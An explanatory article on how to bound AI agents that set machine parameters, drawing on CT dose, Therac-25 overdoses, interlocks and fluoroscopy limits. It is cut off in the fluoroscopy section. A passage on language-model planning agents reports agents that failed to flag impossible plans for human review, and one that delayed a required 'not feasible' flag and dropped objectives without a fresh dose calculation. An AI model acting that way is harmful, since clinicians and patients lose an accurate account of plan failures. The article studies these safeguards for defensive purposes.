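# Hard limits, dose audits and learned policies for AI agents that set parameters on physical equipment

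## Radiation dose, machine settings and the ways to bound them

AI systems have begun to choose the settings of physical machines, including CT scanners, ion traps and vacuum chambers for coating surfaces with thin films. An *agent* is a system that chooses equipment settings to achieve a goal. Most recent agents are either reinforcement-learning policies, trained by trial and error to improve a numerical score, or large language models with access to software tools. A wrong setting can burn a patient or ruin a sample, so whoever installs an agent has to decide how to bound it.

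Medical radiology faced that decision long before AI agents existed. X-ray machines deposit energy in a living body, and automatic controllers have chosen some of their settings for decades. Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators have tried physical cut-offs, software checks, warnings and audits, and accident reports and dose surveys show how well these worked. The record is also worth studying because most regulators assume that one of radiation's harms has no safe level. If they are right, a machine can injure people for years without leaving its permitted range.

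### What the operator sets

An X-ray tube accelerates electrons across a high voltage into a metal target, which gives off X-rays. The patient's tissues absorb some of them and a detector records the rest. In computed tomography (CT) the tube circles the body, and a computer reconstructs cross-sectional images from the measurements.

Tube voltage, in kilovolts (kV), sets the energy of the X-rays. Raising it makes the beam more penetrating and increases output slightly faster than the square of the voltage, so lowering it from 120 to 100 kV with everything else unchanged cuts the dose by about a third. The lower voltage makes the image grainier, but iodine, which doctors inject to make blood vessels visible, stands out better. The mAs setting is the tube current in milliamperes multiplied by the exposure time in seconds. It controls how many X-rays the tube emits, and dose is proportional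 to it. Scan length is how much of the body the beam covers. A longer scan irradiates more tissue but does not change the graininess of each slice.

On most modern CT scanners, the operator chooses a target for image noise, the random graininess that hides faint detail, rather than setting the mAs directly. The scanner then works out the current, so the noise target affects the dose. X-rays arrive at random, so the count at a detector element that should receive N of them on average is typically off by about the square root of N. With 10,000 X-rays the typical error is 100, or 1%, and with 40,000 it is 200, or 0.5%. Relative noise therefore falls as one over the square root of the dose.

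Suppose a scan at 100 mAs shows noise of 10 Hounsfield units, the CT brightness scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Halving the noise to 5 units takes 400 mAs, which is four times the dose, while accepting 14 units lowers the setting to 50 mAs. Real scanners depart somewhat from this inverse-square-root rule, because electronic noise becomes significant at very low doses and newer reconstruction software can suppress noise without extra radiation. The rule sets no upper limit on dose, since more dose always makes the image slightly cleaner and the radiologist sees that improvement.

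Hospitals use different radiation doses for head CT. *Machine Learning Identifies Low Radiation Head CT Protocols* (Yesil, 2026), a brief blog summary of an analysis of dose records, reports that doses vary by up to 3.4-fold, depending on scanner settings.

### Measuring dose

The gray (Gy) measures absorbed dose and equals one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. Diagnostic imaging doses are usually given in milligrays (mGy), or thousandths of a gray. The sievert (Sv) adjusts absorbed dose for the type of radiation and, in the form called effective dose, for how readily each irradiated organ develops cancer. Effective dose expresses a scan of one region as the whole-body dose that would carry about the same risk. American regulators still use the rem, and 100 millirem equal 1 millisievert (mSv). *Mechanistic Effects of Environmental and Medical Low-Dose Radiation Exposure of the Lung*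 puts a person's average dose from natural background radiation at about 2.4 mSv a year, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review* puts the dose from a CT scan of the spine at about 10 mSv.

A CT scanner cannot measure the dose a patient's organs absorb, so its console displays two substitutes. CTDIvol, the volume CT dose index, is the scanner's radiation output in mGy, as measured in a plastic cylinder that is 16 cm across for head scans and usually 32 cm across for body scans. Dose-length product (DLP) is CTDIvol multiplied by scan length. A scan with a CTDIvol of 10 mGy over 30 cm has a DLP of 300 mGy·cm. If the operator extends the scan to 45 cm, the DLP rises to 450 mGy·cm but the CTDIvol stays at 10 mGy, so a bound on CTDIvol alone would not prevent the increase.

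*Diagnostic Reference Levels in Medical Imaging* (Vaño, Miller and colleagues, 2017), the guidance from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), describes both numbers as indices of the dose to standardised phantoms rather than the dose to a particular person. *Frequently asked questions by the health professionals*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), likewise treats such quantities as indicators for comparing one hospital's practice with another's. The difference between the index and the patient's dose matters most for children. A small child scanned with body settings can absorb about twice the displayed figure, because the child has less tissue to shield the organs than the phantom has plastic.

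### Harm with a threshold and harm without one

A large dose of radiation kills so many cells that the skin reddens or blisters, the lens of the eye clouds, or the bone marrow stops making enough blood. *The impact of long-term low-dose ionizing radiation on human health* gives the standard account of these tissue injuries, which is that they occur only above a threshold dose and grow worse as the dose rises. The threshold for temporary reddening of the skin is about 2 Gy, far above the dose from any normal diagnostic scan.

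Cancer follows a different pattern, in which the dose affects the chance of getting the disease but not its severity. Radiation damages DNA, a cell may repair the damage badly, and years later a tumour may grow from it. Regulators estimate the chance with the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that risk in this model rises in a straight line from zero dose, so even the radiation from a flight across the United States adds a little.

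A straight line has a consequence that is easy to compute. If r is the risk per millisievert and d₁ to dₙ are the doses to n people, then

expected extra cancers = r × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

In this model, the expected number of extra cancers depends only on the total dose summed across patients. The Oxford review that AuntMinnieEurope describes estimated that if 100 people each received 100 mSv, one would be expected to develop cancer from it, while 42 would develop cancer anyway. That makes r about 1 in 10,000 per mSv. If a poorly chosen setting adds 2 mSv to each of a million scans, the total is 2 million mSv and the model predicts 200 extra cancers. None of the scans need look abnormal, no patient would have a skin burn, and doctors could not tell which cancers the extra radiation had caused.

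A limit set below the threshold dose for tissue injury prevents that injury. When harm is proportional to dose, a limit rules out only the highest doses, and doses below it still cause harm. *Harm within limits* is harm from settings that each satisfy every limit in force. Radiology has had to take it seriously because of the linear model, which treats harm as proportional to dose.

### The evidence on CT and cancer

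Researchers can estimate how many cancers CT causes by applying a risk model to radiation doses, or by following people who had scans and counting their cancers. The best-known recent estimate uses the first method. Rebecca Smith-Bindman, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues applied risk models from the US National Research Council to organ doses from an international registry, then scaled the result to the 93 million CT examinations that Americans had in 2023. Their paper, *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (2025), projects about 103,000 future cancers, or one for every 900 examinations. Under other assumptions, the total ranged from 80,000 to 127,000.

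The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2025) issued a rebuttal the day after the projection's publication. Cynthia McCollough, a past president of the association, said the projection offers "no direct evidence of any person getting cancer from a CT scan" (AuntMinnie, *AAPM responds to CT cancer risk study*). She also criticized the assumption that a scan carries the same risk for a sick person as for a healthy one. This is a fair complaint, since many very ill patients will not live long enough for a radiation-induced tumour to appear. The American College of Radiology went further, saying that no published study directly linked CT to cancer (Radiology Business, *American College of Radiology criticizes prominent study claiming CT imaging causes cancer*).

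That last claim was hard to defend even then, unless "directly" means proof in an individual patient. Follow-up studies of scanned children had reported an association for more than a decade, and two more large ones have been published since. The first, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, followed 3.7 million children born between 1996 and 2016 in six US health systems and the Canadian province of Ontario. *Study Assesses Cancers in Children Exposed to Medical Imaging* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that the study found 2,961 blood and bone marrow cancers, about a tenth of which the researchers attributed to imaging. One or two head CTs were associated with 1.8 times the risk, and more scans with 3.5 times the risk.

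Members of the same team published results for brain and nervous-system cancers in November 2026. Лищук (2026) summarised them in *Риск педиатрического рака центральной нервной системы повысился после лучевых исследований* for the Russian science site N + 1. The researchers found 1,536 malignant tumours over a median of 12.3 years. They ignored radiation from the two years before each diagnosis, since a tumour already growing may have been the reason for the scan. Excess relative risk, the fractional increase over children with no exposure, was 1.27 per 100 mGy. One head CT corresponded to about 7.9 extra tumours per 10,000 children, or one for every 1,266 scans. A typical head CT gave the brain 66.2 mGy. Applied Radiology's *Study Links Pediatric Medical Imaging to Small but Measurable Increase* (2025) reports a lower mean of 13.7 mGy per head or neck CT in the blood-cancer study, because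 that study counted dose to bone marrow.

In the brain-tumour results, children with a cumulative dose between 1 and 5 mGy had 1.71 times the risk of unexposed children, while the fitted slope predicts about 1.04 times. Radiation alone is unlikely to explain an increase that large, and part of it probably reflects why doctors ordered the scans. Above 5 mGy the risk still rises, unevenly, to 3.85 times that of unexposed children at 150 mGy and more, and this rise is what supports a causal reading.

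Other cohorts support this finding, though the strength of their evidence varies. Almatova, Absattarova and colleagues (2026), in *Radiation safety and cancer risks in pediatric computed tomography*, reviewed seven of them and found excess relative risks for brain tumours of 0.006 to 0.023 per mGy, a range that contains the new North American figure of 0.0127. Adjusting for the reasons children were scanned weakened the associations in several studies but generally did not remove them, though the French cohort's estimate was compatible with no effect. A Korean study of 1.38 million scanned children, *Pediatric computed tomography scan and subsequent risk of malignancy*, also found that risk rose with dose. The evidence on leukaemia is less certain than Almatova and colleagues suggest when they call it the outcome with the strongest association. The meta-analysis *Factors Associated With CT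 Scan Repetition in Pediatrics* pooled two studies and found a risk ratio of 1.23, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 2.12 that is too wide to establish an increase in risk or rule one out.

All of this concerns children. *Expert panel on monitoring radiation doses from recurrent medical diagnostic procedures* notes that few studies have followed people scanned as adults. Yet adults account for 91% of the 103,000 projected cancers. That part of the projection relies on the risk model, which is based mainly on data from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan.

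The survivors' data are thin at low doses. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* describes one analysis in which women showed a clear increase in solid cancers between 125 and 175 mGy and an uncertain one from 20 to 125 mGy, while men showed no statistically significant increase below 300 mGy. These results fit either a straight line or a threshold. Nuclear workers, who accumulate small doses over a career, provide a separate test. Their deaths from solid cancer rose by an estimated 52% per gray, and Lau and Chan (2023) add in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* that the slope roughly doubled when the researchers kept only the low doses. A 2018 assessment cited in *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* found that 38% of the main low-dose studies gave the linear model strong or moderate support, 31% gave it weak to moderate support,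 17% gave it none, and the rest were inconclusive.

Imaging Technology News' *AAPM patients should not forego essential medical imaging* reproduces the AAPM's position that risks below 50 mSv for a single procedure are too small to detect and may not exist. If so, the setting that added 2 mSv to a million scans would have wasted radiation but hurt nobody, and a well-placed limit would be enough protection. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because the childhood cohorts show a risk from head CTs, which have an effective dose of only a few millisieverts. Whether a single abdominal scan poses a risk to an adult remains an open question. Pappas reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the president had instructed to reconsider the linear model, kept it in 2026 because it found no alternative with consensus support. The linear model is the sensible working assumption for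 someone choosing settings for thousands of people.

### Three principles, and why patients have no dose limit

Radiation protection rests on three ICRP principles. *Justification* requires that an exposure do more good than harm, so a doctor who can answer the diagnostic question with ultrasound should not order a CT. *Dose optimisation* requires keeping the dose of a justified exposure as low as is reasonable for its purpose. This principle is usually called ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", and US regulators have proposed dropping it for nuclear facilities. The AAPM endorses the same aim for medical imaging, although it disputes the counting of cases in the cancer projections. *Dose limits* are legal ceilings on the dose a person may receive in a year. In the United States they are 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public.

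The dose limits do not apply to patients. They protect workers and neighbours of nuclear plants from unfairly bearing a risk for somebody else's benefit, whereas patients receive the benefit as well as the risk. One spine CT delivers ten times the public's annual limit, and a radiotherapist may deliberately give a tumour 60 Gy, so any ceiling low enough to be useful would eventually stop somebody's necessary scan or treatment. The law therefore relies on the first two principles to protect patients, and both depend on judgement. Vaño and colleagues give first priority to an image good enough for its clinical purpose, and they warn that a facility with unusually low doses may be producing inadequate images.

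### Five ways to bound a machine

No law caps the patient's dose, so protection depends on the machine and the people around it. The safeguards differ in when they act, what they check and who can override them.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What it examines | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlock | The moment a sensor detects danger | The physical state of the machine | Nobody at the controls; only someone who alters the equipment |
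| Software gate | Before a command reaches the machine | One command | Not the agent; only someone who can change the code or its bounds |
| Alert | After planning, before exposure | One planned scan or examination | An authorised operator, by confirming |
| Reference-level audit | Weeks or months after exposure | The typical dose in a group of patients | Nobody needs to, since it blocks nothing |
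| Learned policy | While someone or something chooses the settings | One case | An operator, if the workflow includes one |

A *hardware interlock* is a physical mechanism, independent of the control software, that stops the machine when it senses a dangerous condition, such as the switch that cuts the beam when somebody opens the door of a radiotherapy room. A *software gate* is deterministic code between an agent and a machine that checks each command against preset bounds and blocks any that exceed them. Both can enforce a *hard limit*, a bound that the controlling software or agent cannot exceed or override. A fault in the computer can disable the gate but leave the interlock working. A gate that checks commands one at a time will also pass fifty permitted exposures in a row, whatever the total dose, unless it keeps a running total.

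An *alert* warns a person that a planned setting exceeds a threshold but leaves the decision to them, so its value depends on whether they stop to think. A *reference-level audit* compares a facility's median dose for one type of examination with a diagnostic reference level (DRL), usually the 75th percentile of surveyed facilities, and prompts an investigation if the median is higher. The audit can detect a small excess dose repeated across many patients, which checks on a single command or scan cannot, but it comes too late for the patients in the sample. Vaño and colleagues forbid using reference levels as alert thresholds for individual patients.

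A *learned policy* is a rule, fitted to data or simulation, that chooses settings based on what is known about a case. It does not enforce a limit, but in practice it narrows the range of settings a machine will use. A good one can pick a lower dose for a thin patient where a fixed limit would have allowed a high one. Its protection is limited by the quality of the data and the score used to fit it.

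### Automatic exposure control

X-ray machines in the 1940s already had a simple counterpart to an AI agent that sets machine parameters. *Automatic exposure control* adjusts X-ray output to reach a set image quality or detector signal. In ordinary radiography, a sensor near the detector accumulates signal, and a circuit ends the exposure when the total reaches a preset value. A thick patient lets fewer X-rays through, so the exposure lasts longer. If the signal never arrives, perhaps because the operator has selected the wrong sensor, a backup timer cuts the beam. The timer sets a hard limit on exposure time, and the controller can end the exposure at any point before that limit.

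CT scanners do this with more information. The scanner first takes a low-dose overview image, which software uses to estimate how strongly each part of the body absorbs X-rays. It then varies the tube current along the body, and often around it, to keep noise near the operator's target. About 4 cm of soft tissue halves the beam, so a patient who is 8 cm thicker needs roughly four times the mAs for the same image noise. The same adjustment lowers the current for a child. UW Medicine's *CT scan radiation doses fell substantially in past decade* attributes the decline partly to better scanners, training, dose monitoring and settings fitted to the individual patient.

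A CT scanner's exposure controller resembles a modern agent in that both measure, compare the result with a number, and adjust. Engineers wrote the controller's rule by hand and can inspect it, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy learns its rule by maximising an objective and may control many settings at once. Neither optimises dose. The exposure controller's target is noise, and it changes the dose only to reach that target. Because dose varies with the inverse square of noise, an operator who tightens the target from 12 Hounsfield units to 10 raises the dose by 44% for every patient scanned afterwards. The controller reports no fault, because it has hit its target. A maximum tube current caps the dose, but hospitals have to set the cap high enough for their largest patients, and for everyone smaller the noise target alone determines the dose.

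## Therac-25: radiotherapy overdoses after hardware interlocks were removed

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, is the standard example of what can go wrong when the software that runs a machine also has to enforce its limits. It gave six people massive overdoses of radiation between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died from their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. The manufacturer never released its development records, so parts of the account are inferred.

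Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built its earlier Therac-20 with the French company CGR by adding a computer to an existing machine for convenience. The Therac-20 kept its mechanical interlocks and protective circuits and could run without the computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, reusing routines from the older machines.

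AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

### Two beams from one machine

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In electron mode, the accelerator produced a thin, low-current beam, and scanning magnets spread it to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, it fired electrons at a metal target to produce X-rays, and a metal cone called a flattener made the X-ray field uniform. The flattener absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the current used in electron mode.

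A turntable held the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would land, and the accelerator was meant to stay off.

The machine could overdose a patient if it used the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position. With no target and flattener in the way and no magnets spreading the beam, the full electron current would hit a small patch of tissue. Older machines had electromechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, the same computer turned the turntable and checked its position by reading three small switches.

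Leveson and Turner give doses in rads, and 100 rads equal 1 Gy. A typical radiotherapy session delivers about 2 Gy to the tumour, and 5 Gy to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it.

| Clinic and date | Estimated dose | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 150–200 Gy, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 130–170 Gy | Died of cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a hip replacement |
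| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure; much lower than at Yakima in 1987 | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 165–250 Gy | Died of the overdose five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 250 Gy in AECL's re-creation | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 80–100 Gy | Already had terminal cancer; died in April of complications from the overdose |

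These figures are rough. When clinics re-created the faults, the doses varied enormously from one machine to another.

### The editing fault

Both Tyler accidents came from a race condition, an error that appears only when tasks running side by side happen to finish in the wrong order. It unfolded in these steps:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays where she meant "e" for electrons, filled in the other fields and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program marked data entry as complete.
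2. One routine loaded the X-ray settings and started setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about 8 seconds.
3. The program should have watched for edits throughout those 8 seconds. A subroutine cleared the flag that kept the watch going at the end of its first short delay, so the program missed any later change.
4. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the magnets were ready. A separate task read the new entry and turned the turntable to the electron position.
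5. The magnet routine finished, found data entry marked as complete and moved on with the X-ray settings still loaded. No part of the software compared those settings with the turntable, and the screen displayed "beam ready".

Only a fast typist could trigger the fault. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine after the March accident but did not reproduce the fault, and they suggested that the patient had suffered an electric shock. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to retrace her keystrokes and practised until he could produce the error at will.

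The machine detected that something was wrong, but it reacted too late and displayed a misleading dose. Its software cut the beam only after three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. The beam also saturated the ion chambers, the sensors that measure dose, so their readings were far too low. In March the console showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, along with the message "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", which an operator could clear with one key. *Medical Devices*, a later retelling of the case, adds that AECL had expected to use such messages only during development.

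The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had after many harmless pauses, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up from the table. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

### The counter that returned to zero

The 1987 Yakima accident had a different cause. While the machine prepared for a treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times and added 1 to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, another task checked the turntable's position. AECL's programmer had stored the counter in a single byte, which holds only the values 0 to 255, so the update amounted to

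counter ← (counter + 1) mod 256.

After 255 the counter went back to 0, and the task skipped the check on every 256th pass.

At Yakima the operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to its treatment position, just as the counter reached zero. The software switched on the full 25 MeV beam with neither the target nor the scanning in place. The console displayed no dose, and the machine paused after 5 or 6 seconds. The operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who was due to receive 0.86 Gy, got roughly 100 times as much.

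The turntable check acted as a software gate. AECL repaired it by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of incrementing it. Hours of ordinary testing could easily have missed the flaw, because an accident required the turntable to be in the wrong position and the operator to press a key during one particular pass.

The two faults account for three of the six accidents. Leveson and Turner could not establish what caused the others, although the Hamilton overdose resembled the 1987 one at Yakima.

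### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the editing fault on the centre's Therac-20. Students trained on the machine, and whenever a new class arrived, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. The problem then disappeared for months. Borger found that beginners edited the treatment settings in unusual ways, and certain sequences of edits triggered the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler.

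The bug injured nobody on the Therac-20, because independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on when the scanning was wrong. There is little doubt about this mechanism, since Borger could reproduce the bug and watch the hardware contain it. Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 is close to a controlled experiment, although it covers only the editing fault and the machines differed in other ways. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that nobody can judge software safe apart from the machine it controls.

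The fuses in Chicago had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody had traced the cause. Because the interlock protected patients, the fault looked like a minor electrical problem. A proper investigation might have exposed the bug before the Tyler patients were hurt.

### Repairs that did not depend on the software

AECL at first treated each accident as a separate fault. It blamed the Hamilton overdose on a turntable switch and modified the switch assembly, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. It then told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at Yakima later cited this claim to explain why they had not suspected the machine when a patient developed burns in December 1985.

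A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had already recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position. Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked for one in November 1985, but AECL did not install it at the time. After the Tyler accidents, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them, as an interim remedy, to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard.

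AECL's first full repair plan, in June 1986, included a hardware cut-off, but no clinic had received the cut-off when the last accident happened seven months later. In February 1987 the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise clinics to stop routine use of the machine, and that advice stood until August.

The final plan, in July 1987, contained dozens of changes. The most important was the *single-pulse shutdown circuit*. An accelerator delivers its beam in short pulses, and this circuit compared the ion-chamber signal from each pulse with a fixed threshold. If one reading exceeded the threshold, the circuit blocked the trigger for the next pulse without involving the software. The old software shutdown, which needed three high readings, had let the beam run for 0.3 seconds.

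AECL also fitted a potentiometer, a variable resistor whose voltage varies with the turntable's angle. It gave operators a position reading independent of the three switches. A hardware interlock on the turntable then kept the beam off unless the turntable was in a treatment position.

The shutdown circuit relied on ion chambers, but the turntable had none in the mirror position. The circuit alone might therefore have missed the Yakima overdose of January 1987, when the turntable was in that position and the console registered no dose. An interlock on the turntable's position would have prevented that overdose.

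The shutdown circuit's independence from the software mattered because nobody could list every software fault. An FDA official wrote in February 1987 that finding all the software's failure modes was impossible, and that others might cause serious injury even if AECL's latest correction worked. The circuit didn't depend on finding them, because it stopped the beam after one excessive pulse whether the cause was fast typing, a counter error or a bug that no one had found yet.

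### More than one missing part

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause, whether a software bug or the missing interlocks that the comparison with the Therac-20 points to. Their list of contributing factors also includes AECL's failure to follow up accident reports, poor software engineering, and risk estimates that engineers and hospitals trusted too much.

The missing hardware probably explains why the software faults killed people, but not why there were six accidents rather than one. Better follow-up would have stopped the series earlier, even without a new circuit. The physicist at Marietta asked AECL in 1985 whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, and its engineers replied three days later that it could not. According to Hager, AECL told the Tyler hospital in March 1986 that it knew of no other overdoses, though it had investigated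 the one at Hamilton. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, so operators got used to pressing the key and carrying on.

### What an interlock cannot judge

An interlock compares a physical quantity with a fixed value. It can catch a beam 100 times too strong, but not a permitted dose that is wrong for the patient. At a 1986 meeting, Therac-25 users also discussed problems that caused underdosing of 10 to 30%. A patient prescribed 60 Gy would then receive 42 to 54 Gy, perhaps too little to destroy the tumour, and a circuit that detects excessive pulses would not catch the error.

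The same applies to a modest overdose. If somebody enters 2.2 Gy per session instead of 2 Gy, the patient receives 66 Gy over 30 sessions rather than 60 Gy, even though every pulse is normal and the machine delivers the dose entered. Treatment planning is meant to prevent that error. Specialists choose dose goals for the tumour and the organs around it, and software calculates the beams to meet them.

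### Interlocks on present machines

Modern rules keep the beam's safeguards separate from the treatment plan. The Iowa Legislature's *Therapeutic radiation machines* (2026), in force since July 2026, requires redundant beam monitors, each able to stop the beam on its own. On machines built since July 1997, a failure in one monitor must not affect the other. The primary monitor ends treatment at the planned number of monitor units, the measure of beam output. If the design includes a secondary monitor, it must be able to end treatment by the time the output exceeds the planned number by 15% or 40 units.

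Other clauses cover the hazards seen on the Therac-25. A machine with both modes needs an interlock to ensure that it emits the selected type of radiation, and it cannot fire until the right flattener or scattering foil is in position. Changing a preset value during an interruption ends the treatment automatically. If a fault could raise the dose rate to more than ten times the specified maximum, a separate device must limit it to twice that maximum and stop the beam once the excess dose passes 4 Gy. That is two ordinary sessions' worth of radiation and a small fraction of what the Tyler patients received. The machine may be used only if the operator can see and hear the patient.

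Commercial machines have comparable safeguards. *The lifetime of a linac monitor unit ion chamber* describes a Varian accelerator with two separately sealed ion chambers and an interlock that stops a lopsided beam. *Acceptance procedure for the linear accelerator component of the 1.5 T MRI‐linac* describes an Elekta machine that has a second independent chamber and interrupts treatment when the two dose readings differ too much.

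It is harder to say how independent these safeguards are of software, because Iowa's rule specifies what an interlock must achieve and mostly leaves the engineering to the manufacturer. Leveson wrote in 2017 that engineers in many industries were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained.

All these devices compare the beam with the plan, so they cannot detect a bad plan. Under the Iowa rule, people are responsible for judging the plan. A radiation therapy physicist supervises and reviews the dose calculations and advises the treating doctor on planning as needed.

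### Language model agents that write treatment plans

Researchers have begun to use language models for parts of radiotherapy planning. A human planner sets priorities for the dose goals, checks the calculated dose, adjusts the priorities and tries again, and a model can imitate that process. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), a review, describes a test on 35 cervical cancer cases in which two general-purpose models took an average of 10 and 16 minutes to complete a plan. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) lets users refine an automatically generated plan with written instructions. Its developers say the system needs more work before clinical use.

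The most informative study asks whether an agent recognises when it should stop. Nusrat and Thind (2026), in *OpenGray*, gave planning systems head-and-neck cases with known correct decisions. Some requests were impossible, and the right response was to refer them for human review. In one type, the tumour target overlapped the jawbone. Each shared voxel, a small cube of the scan, could have a dose high enough for the target or low enough for the bone, but not both. If the two share O voxels, and the goals allow at most m underdosed target voxels and n overdosed bone voxels, then no plan can succeed when

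O > m + n.

With 50 shared voxels and allowances of 10 and 15, at least 25 voxels must violate one goal or the other.

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra made the right decision 92.1% of the time, but it referred only 25% of these overlap cases. In every case it missed, it used up its three attempts and submitted a plan that listed the unmet goals without calling the request impossible. A hand-written arithmetic check using the same case summary identified nine of the ten overlap cases. Such a check is reliable only for conflicts its programmer anticipated. The software gates that researchers now put between language model agents and laboratory instruments have the same weakness.

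Nusrat and Thind also examined 39 planning runs by SAGE, a language model agent that works inside Eclipse, a commercial planning system. The runs covered 31 patients, each prescribed 21 Gy in a single session. In 35 runs the plan met every goal, usually at the first attempt. In the other four, one goal failed at all ten attempts the agent was allowed.

SAGE correctly identified the failing goals in all 88 of its replies, but its developers had given it no action for stopping or asking for review. For one patient, its instructions required a "not feasible" flag if a dose limit was still failing after four attempts. SAGE received only its three latest results and no attempt number, so it counted three attempts and put off the flag. In another run, it abbreviated its list of objectives on the ninth attempt, and only one objective reached Eclipse. Neither the ninth attempt nor the tenth and last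 produced a new dose calculation, and the log repeated the old values.

Several checks can catch a poor plan after an agent has finished. Eclipse calculates the dose and reports which goals the plan meets. Hospitals can run separate software that checks the plan for structural and dose errors, and a physicist can review the result with the doctor. The accelerator's interlocks come last. In one unsuccessful SAGE run, the plan would have delivered at least 12 Gy to between 11.6 and 12.3 cm³ of healthy brain, exceeding the limit of 10 cm³. Working interlocks don't stop a plan for missing a dose goal, so a reviewer has to notice the problem before treatment starts.

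## Fluoroscopy: a legal limit on dose rate but none on total dose

Fluoroscopy is live X-ray imaging. Doctors use it to watch their instruments on a screen while they steer a catheter through an artery, open a narrowed vessel with a stent, or destroy a patch of heart tissue that causes an irregular beat. The X-rays stay on for as long as the doctor presses a pedal or switch. Diagnostic examinations usually need little beam time, but a difficult procedure can need two hours or more.

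The circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 limited the radiation in each pulse. US law similarly requires manufacturers to build a maximum dose rate into fluoroscopes, but it doesn't limit the total dose a patient receives during a procedure. A fluoroscope can therefore burn a patient even when its software and hardware work correctly.

### How the controller sets the beam

In many rooms the X-ray tube and the detector sit at opposite ends of a C-shaped arm that swings around the patient. An automatic controller adjusts the beam as the arm moves. FDA's *Performance Standard for Diagnostic X-ray Systems and their Major Components* defines this *automatic exposure rate control* as a device that adjusts the machine's settings to obtain a required quantity of radiation per unit time at a chosen location. It is a continuous version of the automatic exposure control used in ordinary radiography,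 and it typically works as a loop:

1. The doctor presses the pedal, and X-rays pass through the patient to the detector.
2. The controller compares the detector's signal with a preset target.
3. If the signal is too weak, the controller raises the tube voltage, the current or the length of each X-ray pulse. If the signal is too strong, it lowers them.
4. It repeats the comparison until the image is bright enough, and starts adjusting again whenever the arm or the patient moves.

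As on a CT scanner, 8 cm more tissue requires roughly four times the output. The extra tissue can come from a larger patient or a steep angle. A beam that crosses 20 cm of tissue when it points straight through the body crosses about 28 cm when the arm tilts by 45 degrees. The controller's target is at the detector, on the far side of the patient, and the control loop does not measure the dose to the skin where the beam enters, which is the highest.

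### The limits on rate

The law limits the rate of *air kerma*, the energy that X-rays transfer to charged particles in each kilogram of air. Air kerma is measured in grays, like absorbed dose, but it describes the beam without a patient in it. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, a fluoroscope made since May 1995 must not be able to exceed 88 mGy per minute in normal use. Some machines also have a high-level mode, with a limit of 176 mGy per minute, for when the doctor needs a clearer picture. The operator has to hold down a special control to use this mode, and a tone sounds throughout.

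When the controller reaches the limit, it stops raising the output, but the X-rays continue. Suppose a large patient requires 120 mGy per minute to produce the target signal. The controller holds the beam at 88, so the detector gets 73% of the target signal and the image is about 17% grainier. The doctor can work with the poorer image, which may take longer, or switch to the high-level mode.

A third option is to record images for later viewing. The rate limits do not apply during recording, which usually needs a much higher dose rate than live viewing.

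The limits also apply at a specified point, which may not be where the patient's skin is. On most C-arm machines, inspectors measure 30 cm in front of the detector, which is 70 cm from the tube if the detector is 100 cm away from it. Radiation weakens with the square of distance, so skin only 50 cm from the tube receives (70/50)² = 1.96 times the measured rate. A machine running at the legal limit of 88 mGy per minute would deliver 172 mGy per minute to the skin. FDA acknowledged in a 2002 proposal to revise the rules, *Electronic Products; Performance Standard for Diagnostic X-Ray Systems and Their Major Components*, that the dose rate at the skin could exceed the legal maximum on a compliant machine.

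### From a permitted rate to a burn

If the beam stays on one patch of skin, the dose there is the rate multiplied by the time:

total dose = dose rate × beam time.

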